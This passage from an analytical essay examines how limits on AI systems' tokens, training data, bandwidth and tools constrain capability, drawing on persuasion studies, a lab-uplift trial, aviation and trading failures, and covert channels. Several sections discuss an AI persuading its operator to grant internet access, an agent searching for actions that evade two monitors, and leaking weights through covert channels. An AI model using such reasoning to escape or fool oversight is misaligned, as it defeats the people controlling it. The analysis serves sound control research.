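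Telling a model whether a submission is right or wrong conveys at most one bit, but McFadyen and colleagues found that this feedback helped considerably on expert questions and on one of the software benchmarks, where the model could use it to direct its next attempt. This suggests that on some tasks an operator could restrict a system by withholding the results of its attempts. That would be difficult in hacking, where the attacked computer shows whether the attack worked.

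Token budgets also affect estimates of how long a task AI agents can manage. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of hacking task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. For the most advanced models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. An agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on a week's work.

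A token cap could therefore plausibly limit an agent's ability to complete long projects. An agent held to a million tokens per project would find even hour-long tasks difficult. But to enforce such a cap, the operator would have to know where one project ends and another begins. The summaries that let McFadyen's agents continue past their normal memory could also let a user stop at the cap, save a summary and carry on in a new session. A cap on the user's total tokens would prevent this, unless the user could open more accounts.

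A token cap also limits models less as they improve. AISI compared seven models on simulated computer networks, including one that takes 32 steps to attack. With a cap of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 of those steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Giving a model ten times as many tokens improved its performance by at most 59%. The steps aren't equally hard, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but performance improved far more between the two models than it did with a tenfold increase in tokens.

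### Removing material from the training data

A developer can also restrict a model's inputs by leaving material out of its training data, which lowers the starting term I(0) in the input-boxing argument. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by leaving out biology that might help someone make a weapon.

They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, all on the same amount of text. One learned from the unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list based on papers about dangerous biology. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a second program checked the documents flagged in the final phase and kept those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

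To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the researchers tested the models on questions about related but harmless facts. The standard multiple-choice version was easy to cheat on, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore added a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

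The ignorance was also hard to reverse by retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, which took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. The models still resisted relearning it, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. This matters for models with public weights, because anyone can download and retrain them.

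Supplying the information in the prompt was much more effective. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models on each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. At one bit per character, a 1,500-character abstract contains about 1,500 bits, and that was enough to undo the effect, for that one question, of removing a twelfth of the training documents.

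This is less alarming than it sounds, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract and so test little more than careful reading. Making a weapon would take many facts from different places, and a model without knowledge of the subject might not search for the right ones. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can give a model a search tool can use the tool directly, so the model may add little. However, these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from what remained.

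Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous material, made it harder for the filtered models to use the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood retraining and an abstract together. Filtering therefore seems most useful when the developer also controls what reaches the model later. The developer loses that control once the weights are public, because users then decide what goes into the prompt. A company that keeps its model's weights private could, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts.

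### Why a low score with few tools is not a ceiling on harm

Suppose a model fails a hacking test with no code interpreter, a poor memory and a limit of 2 million tokens. The failure doesn't rule out serious damage, because a person who misuses the model may give it a better harness and more tokens. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound.

In its first tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI found that the model couldn't complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial ones. The failure was therefore almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of the institute's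 simulated networks, according to McFadyen and colleagues.

Average success rates are also a poor measure when one success is enough. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success. At $10 an attempt, that costs $500. A defender who notices the early failures can prevent some of the later successes, but a test in a sealed laboratory doesn't measure this effect.

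Most tests also don't measure how much damage an action does. The request that deleted PocketOS's database would count as one completed action on a benchmark, or as none if the task was something else. A system with few tools can score badly on every test and still have access to the one tool it would need to do serious damage.

Testers could raise the budget until the score stops improving, and AISI is working on ways to tell when that has happened. This is worth doing, but a flat curve shows only that more of the same resource no longer helps. In the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 59.3% and then to 62.7% as its reasoning effort increased from high to maximum. Someone who saw only those three results might reasonably have guessed that it was approaching a limit in the sixties. The same model scored over 96% without any reasoning effort when its earlier reasoning was preserved.

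## Experiments on systems that can only talk to people

A chatbot without tools can affect the world only through people who act on what it writes. The same would be true of an oracle that answers in free text. In recent trials, AI systems have been very good at getting people to change an opinion or give away a small sum, but much less good at helping beginners do laboratory work.

### Persuasion by text

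*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that was trying to change their mind, then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and had about seven turns. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

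The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 |
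| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | about 12.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

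The format favoured the AI in some ways. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, and the chat software stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI is more persuasive than experts over text, but it doesn't show whether the same is true in a courtroom or on a doorstep.

### What happens when the AI has to write like a person

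The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested the AI with messages of about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds. It scored 4.2 points lower with these limits and tied with the coached debaters.

This is one of the cleanest tests of a limit on throughput, because the researchers slowed the AI down without retraining it. Without the limit, the AI shifted opinions by about 13.8 points. It kept about 70% of that effect when it used a fifth of the words per message.

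The slower AI was probably less persuasive because it made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, so an AI that makes things up quickly may lose little persuasiveness by doing so. But the experiment changed message length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more.

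Earlier work by the same group also suggests that information makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message for one model and 52% more for another, which implies that conversation shifted opinions by about 10 points and the message by about 7. The message contains only about 1,200 bits, and the AI got no feedback. A chatbot limited to one short message per person would therefore still keep most of its influence on opinions.

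Neither experiment varied only the number of messages. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the maximum length of an argument and found that longer arguments were more persuasive, but it tested models persuading other models, so its result is weak evidence about people.

### From opinions to actions

Donating costs people money, unlike changing an opinion rating. In a donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

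Similar effects appear in other low-stakes decisions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.1% of people in one chat condition chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected if they had picked at random from the five on offer. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

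The petition studies also give a reason to doubt that slowing an AI down would stop it from influencing what people do. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still worked. If people's actions depend less on the volume of facts than their opinions do, a cap on words may weaken an AI's arguments about policy but barely reduce its ability to get people to act. Nobody seems to have tested a slowed-down AI on donations or petitions.

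The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it increased signing mostly among people who did. Much of its effect was therefore to get sympathetic people to do something easy. That is different from getting people to act against their interests, which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a very weak test of that prediction.

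### Helping beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people do something they didn't know how to do. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

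The main measure was whether people completed three tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

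After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a modest hindrance or a substantial help, but a tenfold improvement looks very unlikely for these users and models. Other results also suggested a benefit, as people with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

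The models had the book knowledge. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Models working alone often did better than beginners with AI. The person apparently limited the results even when the task was to type an answer, and in a laboratory the person also has to work with their hands.

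### Why a donation is easier than a virus

To get a donation, the AI has to influence only one decision, because the donor already knows how to give money and the payment system does the rest. In the laboratory, a beginner had to understand, remember and physically carry out the AI's advice for up to 156 hours, and a mistake at one step could spoil the later ones.

The information the model received was also limited. If someone's cells were dying, the model had only what that person noticed and mentioned, or what a photograph showed, and forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words.

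A more capable model would help with some of these problems but not all. Hong and colleagues report that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and that newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors. A better interface, such as a system that watches the work and corrects it, might do more than a better model to make up for poor manual skill. The trial ended in August 2025, and several generations of general models have appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra, so its estimate should not be used as a limit on what current models can add. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public.

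The trial also made the task easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, which people would have to obtain themselves in a real attempt, but it made the task harder by banning study at home and stopping after eight weeks. It's therefore hard to say whether beginners would do better or worse outside the trial.

More importantly, an AI system trying to get laboratory work done would have little reason to rely on a beginner when it could email a professional laboratory, as in Jackson's example. OpenAI has worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test how GPT-5 proposes and revises ideas for laboratory work. That test is closer to Jackson's example than the novice trial is. The novice trial is therefore reassuring about untrained people using a chatbot, but much less so about a chatbot with access to professionals.

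### Can a few hundred bits per second steer a person?

Some people worry about "superpersuasion", an ability to talk almost anyone into almost anything. billjackson7 argues that the "hypnotic" version is unlikely because conversation carries too little information. An AI in conversation receives and sends only a few hundred bits per second. It would have to use these to estimate the state of someone's brain well enough to reliably make them take specific actions over minutes, hours or days. Meanwhile the person would drift away from the plan, for instance because friends told them to stop.

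The channel is even narrower than he assumes, since people read at only a few tens of bits per second. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The conversations averaged about 1,310 words in just over ten minutes, or roughly 13 bits per second for both speakers together, ignoring tone of voice. Opinions still moved towards whichever side the researchers had assigned to the model, even though they hadn't told the model to persuade anyone. So influence doesn't require a few hundred bits per second.

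The hard part of controlling a person's choices in detail is getting them to obey, not bandwidth. If an AI dictated 50 choices a day, each with eight options, naming them all would take 150 bits, which would fit into about 12 seconds of such a conversation.

The petition results give an idea of how hard this is. Suppose 30% of people would sign anyway and 50% sign after talking to the AI, a gain close to the larger one in the experiments. The AI has then changed the outcome for about 20 out of 100 people, which is a very large effect for a campaign. But for any one person, knowing whether the AI tried to persuade them barely helps predict whether they will sign. Complete control over that person's decision, measured as mutual information, would be 1 bit. The AI has at most about 0.03 bits, even though the conversation contains thousands of bits.

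This supports Jackson's conclusion, but for a different reason than his. His reasoning suggests an AI should become much more persuasive when it knows more about the person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions their age, politics and other details. The information made the models only about 0.4 points more persuasive. Current models seem to persuade mainly with arguments that work on many people. A future system might make better use of the same information.

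Opinions do drift back, but too slowly to support Jackson's argument. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect on opinions remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If opinions take weeks to drift back and a conversation takes fifteen minutes, an AI that talks to someone every day has plenty of time to correct the drift. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. People may also abandon specific plans much faster than opinions, since one phone call to a friend can end a plan.

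Evidence about longer contact is limited. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people became very slightly more willing to follow a chatbot's advice over repeated sessions. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that a chatbot's effect on patients' medical tests was still visible three to six months after they lost access to it, although some patients may have later used other AI tools.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether an AI can direct individuals over days. For a week, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. The AI wrote short messages and waited before replying, so it didn't have the speed that helped AI against the debaters. On the last day, each partner asked the person to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so for the AI and four for the human. The sample is tiny,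 the two partners recommended different apps, and participants had agreed to talk to both every day. Still, the result suggests that limiting a chatbot to human speed wouldn't stop it from winning someone's trust.

Even a 46% success rate falls far short of control. If a plan needed one person to agree to ten requests in a row, each with an independent 46% chance, it would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts. Someone who has agreed once may be more likely to agree again, which would raise the odds, but real plans would also involve requests riskier than installing an app.

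An AI that can approach many people doesn't need to control any particular one. If it had a 1 in 2,400 chance with each person, it could expect about four successes among 10,000 people. Jackson's argument is therefore much stronger as a case that an AI can't steer a chosen person than as a case that it can't find a willing one. The people who refuse provide some protection, because any of them might report the request.

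An AI trying to talk its way out of a narrow interface has to persuade a particular person, the one who controls its internet access, so the low odds apply. None of these trials tested anything like that. The operator would know they were talking to an AI, would probably be breaking a rule by agreeing, and might lose their job, so they should be harder to persuade than someone with a spare £1. But an operator may talk to the system every day for months, and the request may look like a sensible way to get work done. The slow fading of persuasion doesn't protect against this either, since the operator has to agree only once.

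## What other fields learned by limiting automated systems

Engineers and regulators have spent decades deciding how far, how fast and how hard automatic systems may act. When those limits failed, official investigators often worked out why. The records from aviation and trading are especially useful because they include cases where people under commercial pressure relaxed a limit or never connected one.

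### Aircraft and limited authority

Under the principle of limited authority, aircraft designers restrict how far an automatic system can move a control, so that the pilot can still overcome a fault. For example, an airliner has a small wing at its tail, the horizontal stabiliser, which tilts to push the nose up or down. The pilot makes quick corrections with the elevator, a hinged panel on the stabiliser's rear edge. Suppose the elevator can make up for 3 degrees of unwanted stabiliser movement. If an automatic system can move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees in total, the pilot can counteract any wrong movement it makes, and designers don't have to predict how the system will fail.

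Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, the engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was high.

The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at higher speeds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing's test pilots found that it handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing therefore let MCAS act at low speeds too and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much.

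That limit applied to each command, but the commands could add up. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. If the sensor kept reporting a high angle, MCAS acted again five seconds after the pilot released the switch used to correct the stabiliser. With the elevator in the example above, the stabiliser would be beyond the pilot's control after two uncorrected commands of 2.5 degrees, or six of 0.6 degrees.

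The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off with a sensor that a repairer had miscalibrated. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A similar crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed another 157 people in March 2019. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX until November 2020.

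### Why the earlier safety analysis no longer applied

Any confidence in the 0.6-degree version was little reason to trust a version with four times the authority and a wider range of speeds. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes the change as one from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". According to the House committee, the team also found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the expansion.

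Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. In 2013, some of its employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied to the committee that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name, and about its wider operating range. That may be true, but the information reached separate groups in pieces. The FAA's process produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the 737 MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

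The remaining safeguard was the pilot, who could need more time to respond than the rules allowed for. Under federal guidelines, pilots are expected to respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic", according to a CBS News report on the House investigation. A response that slow makes the time term in the harm-before-stop formula at least two and a half times its assumed value.

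Boeing had already built a more restricted MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. According to the House committee, it acted only once per activation, had less power to push the nose down and used at least two sensors. The pilot could override it by pulling back on the stick. Boeing therefore knew how to build these tighter limits when it left them out of the airliner.

The FAA eventually required similar limits on the 737 MAX. MCAS may now act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it must stop while the pilot still has enough elevator movement to control the aircraft, so the size of the limit depends on what the pilot can counteract. The FAA also required that the aircraft stay safe after a fault in the stabiliser system even if the crew is slow to carry out an emergency procedure.

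### When an input is too narrow

MCAS could not distinguish a dangerously high angle from a broken sensor, because both produced the same reading. Better analysis of that reading can't add the missing information, by the data processing inequality. A second sensor can show that one of the two is wrong, but not which one. The revised MCAS therefore does nothing when the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

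If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight about once in 10 billion flights. But the failures may not be independent, because a workshop that miscalibrates one sensor may miscalibrate the other in the same way, and then the two will agree on a false reading.

Restricting what a system can sense is not always the cautious choice. A purchasing agent that can't see the stock list will order things the company already has. An operator who narrows a system's inputs to contain it should also reduce what it can do when it is mistaken.

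### Knight Capital's missing limits

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. The figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old code. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept sending smaller orders even after those orders were complete. The smaller orders produced over 4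 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

Knight had several things that resembled limits, but none of them stopped the orders.

| Safeguard | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Check that orders going out match orders coming in | No adequate check at the point where orders left for the market |
| Cap on total exposure | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, with no connection to the software that sent orders |
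| Cap on price | A limit of 9.5% from the market price, which did not apply to these 212 orders |
| Alarm | 97 automatic emails before the market opened, which staff generally did not review |
| Monitoring | A screen that relied on people, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Rule for disconnecting a faulty system | None |

Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. At a steady pace, these positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit had been able to block orders, it would have stopped the trading in about a second. Knight would then have lost roughly $140,000, assuming losses were proportional to the size of the positions.

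Knight's staff made matters worse by guessing that the new code was at fault and removing it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old code too. A quick response reduces harm only if the people responding know what to do, but cutting the whole system off from the market would not have required them to diagnose the fault.

A rule already required brokers to have automatic limits. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

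### The crash and the five-second pause

Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, a rate limit helped cause a crash. A fund manager was using a program to sell E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a pace of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The 9% rule kept the program's sales to a small share of the market, but those sales led other automated traders to trade more, which raised the volume and therefore the pace at which the program was allowed to sell. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the rule allows 900 sales in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, the rule allows 9,000, even though no more people want to buy. A cap provides little protection when the system can raise the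 quantity the cap is based on.

The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reported their investigation of the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to FOW's summary of the findings, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover.

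During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. The IFM (2011), a financial education body, notes that the pause came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. Slides from the CFTC and SEC (2010) also show that the rebound began at the pause. Most people cannot understand a crash in five seconds, but a pause that long can interrupt a chain of automatic reactions and give new buy orders time to arrive.

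CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, but it ran the safeguard and had an interest in saying so. The best evidence for its claim is that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose, so the recovery didn't depend on the original seller stopping. But this was one event with nothing to compare it with, and the safeguard acts only during extreme falls, some of which would reverse anyway.

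The recovery was also incomplete. The FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting than before. Pausing one market also didn't protect the others. FOW reports a second liquidity crisis, a shortage of willing buyers and sellers, at about the same time. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, but CME cancelled none of its own, according to its chairman's Senate testimony (Duffy, 2010).

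An official advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news caused the next fall, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The best length probably depends on who has to respond. Trading programs can submit new orders within five seconds, but people checking whether news is true may need hours.

### Halts and speed bumps

After the crash, American exchanges began to halt trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Limits like this can be sensible individually but interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, under a later version of the rules, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to a research note by SEC staff. Traders can't easily tell what a fund is worth when the shares its price depends on are halted.

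A speed bump is a much smaller delay that an exchange adds to every order or to certain kinds of order. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay is meant to stop the fastest trading firms from profiting from prices that slower participants haven't yet updated. It is roughly a 700th of a typical person's reaction time, so it is too short to help a human supervisor.

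These races between machines appear to be costly. In a study for Britain's financial regulator, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill examined messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade. They found that races typically last 5 to 10 millionths of a second and account for about a fifth of trading volume in the largest shares. They estimated that eliminating the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. The estimate assumes a successful reform, and they did not test a speed bump.

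The details of a delay determine who benefits from it. In Canada, the exchange TSX Alpha delayed most orders by a few milliseconds but let some traders avoid the delay. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that traders offering prices on Alpha gained because they could use this exemption to withdraw their offers after seeing trades elsewhere, while conditions worsened for others in the wider market. An operator who slows an AI system should likewise check which other systems remain fast, particularly if an attacker might be using one.

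### Robots that work beside people

Factories traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences. When someone works inside the fence to program a robot, the international standard ISO 10218 limits the robot's tool to 250 millimetres a second. If the person takes half a second to release the switch that allows the robot to move, the tool travels 12.5 centimetres before it starts to brake, compared with a metre if it were moving at two metres a second.

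Some newer robots share a workspace with people all day, so their designers must assume collisions will happen. ISO/TS 15066, a specification published in 2016, limits how hard such a robot may press or strike each part of the body. To find the pressure limits, researchers in Mainz pressed a probe against 100 adult volunteers at 29 points on the body and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain begins well before serious injury, so limits based on pain leave a margin of safety.

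Designers can then turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring:

v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the mass of the robot's moving part with that of the body part. For the chest, the specification allows 140 newtons of steady force, or 280 in a brief impact. If the chest has the specified stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and mass of 40 kilograms, and the robot's moving part has a mass of 10 kilograms, then μ is 8 kilograms and the robot may strike the chest at up to 0.63 metres a second. If the moving part has a mass of 40 kilograms instead, the limit falls to 0.40 metres a second.

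This is the clearest example in these fields of setting a machine's limit by first deciding how much harm is tolerable. The limit depends heavily on what the machine is holding. A knife concentrates the same force on a much smaller area than a rubber gripper does, so a speed that is safe with the gripper can be deadly with the knife. A factory that gives its robot a new tool therefore has to work out the limit again, even if the arm and its software are unchanged.

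### Computer security and tolerated leaks

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer who runs someone else's program on private data could stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program could hide information in the bill it sends for its services, or signal to another program by repeatedly locking and unlocking a file that both can use. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, which another program could detect as changes in speed. Lampson called paths like the last one covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information at all.

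Closing every such path takes a lot of resources, because programs on a shared computer inevitably affect one another. To hide changes in computer use, for example, the operator might have to reserve a fixed share of the machine for the program, even when the program is idle.

The US Department of Defense accepted a compromise in its standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book from the colour of its cover. The edition of 1985 gives these guidelines for covert channels:

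- A rate above 100 bits per second counts as high, because many older computer terminals ran at about that speed.
- A maximum rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, because closing such slow channels can cost a great deal.
- Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

Whether 1 bit per second is slow depends on the size of the secret. At that rate, a program would need about 50,000 years to leak the 1.6 trillion bits of the large language model described earlier, but only 50 seconds to leak a 50-bit password. In a day it could send 86,400 bits, which is about 14,000 words of English if it compresses them well. The threshold applies to each channel separately, so ten channels that each carry 0.9 bits per second would all be acceptable, even though together they would carry 9 bits per second.

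The Orange Book's thresholds are therefore most convincing for data that are valuable only in bulk. AI companies that limit how much data can leave the computers storing their models' weights rely on the same reasoning, as the next section describes. Protecting a password still requires capping the total amount leaked or changing the password often.

### What carries over to AI systems

Neither MCAS nor Knight's servers tried to evade oversight. The safeguards that would have helped in those cases correct mistakes by the people in charge, so they should also work on an AI system that isn't trying to evade them. Like Knight, an AI agent needs a spending limit that can block its orders. Someone also has to repeat the safety tests when the agent receives a new tool.

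Repeating these tests will be harder in practice. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the changes to the 737 MAX, whereas a company can connect an AI agent to a new database in an afternoon. Operators can't review every such change as thoroughly as the FAA did, so they would need to decide in advance which changes require new tests. These should include changes to a system's memory, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

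Calculations that assume accidental failure work badly for an AI agent that can look for weaknesses. A second sensor makes an aircraft safer because the two are unlikely to fail by accident at the same time. Similarly, if two automatic monitors each miss 1% of an agent's harmful actions, independently, both will miss only about 1 in 10,000. But if the agent can search for actions that neither monitor recognises, it may get past both almost every time.

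There is also no equivalent of the Mainz experiments for most of what AI systems do. Robot designers can rely on people's chests to bruise in roughly the same way next year as they do now. Nobody has measured how many emails a day an AI system can send before they do serious harm, and the answer would depend on what the emails contain and who receives them.

Computer security is the best guide to a system that might resist its limits, because people in that field expected hostile programs from the start. The Orange Book asks for the maximum rate of a covert channel, whatever the program normally sends. AI operators could likewise assume that a system will use every channel as fully as possible, but they can do this only for channels they have found. In 2018, 45 years after Lampson's paper, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack to which most computers then in use were vulnerable. It makes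 a processor leak secrets through tiny differences in how quickly it reads its memory.

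## Limits now placed on AI systems, what they cost and how they are loosened

AI companies already restrict what their systems can read, which computers those systems can contact and how much customers can use them. Many of these limits are defaults that users can relax.

### What a coding agent can reach

Two settings, the sandbox and the approval policy, limit the commands that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs on a computer. The sandbox determines what the commands can technically do, such as which files they can change and whether they can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask the user, for example before it leaves the sandbox.

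OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the usual settings for a folder of program code. Commands can edit the code without asking, but they can't edit Codex's configuration file in that folder, because changing it might let the agent loosen its own limits. Network access is off. Commands can read most other files on the computer, including some that may contain passwords, because the tools that build software need libraries stored in many different places.

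OpenAI therefore let the agent read widely but blocked the most obvious output, so a command that comes across a password can't upload it. This seems reasonable, since a coding agent that could read only one folder would fail at many ordinary jobs.

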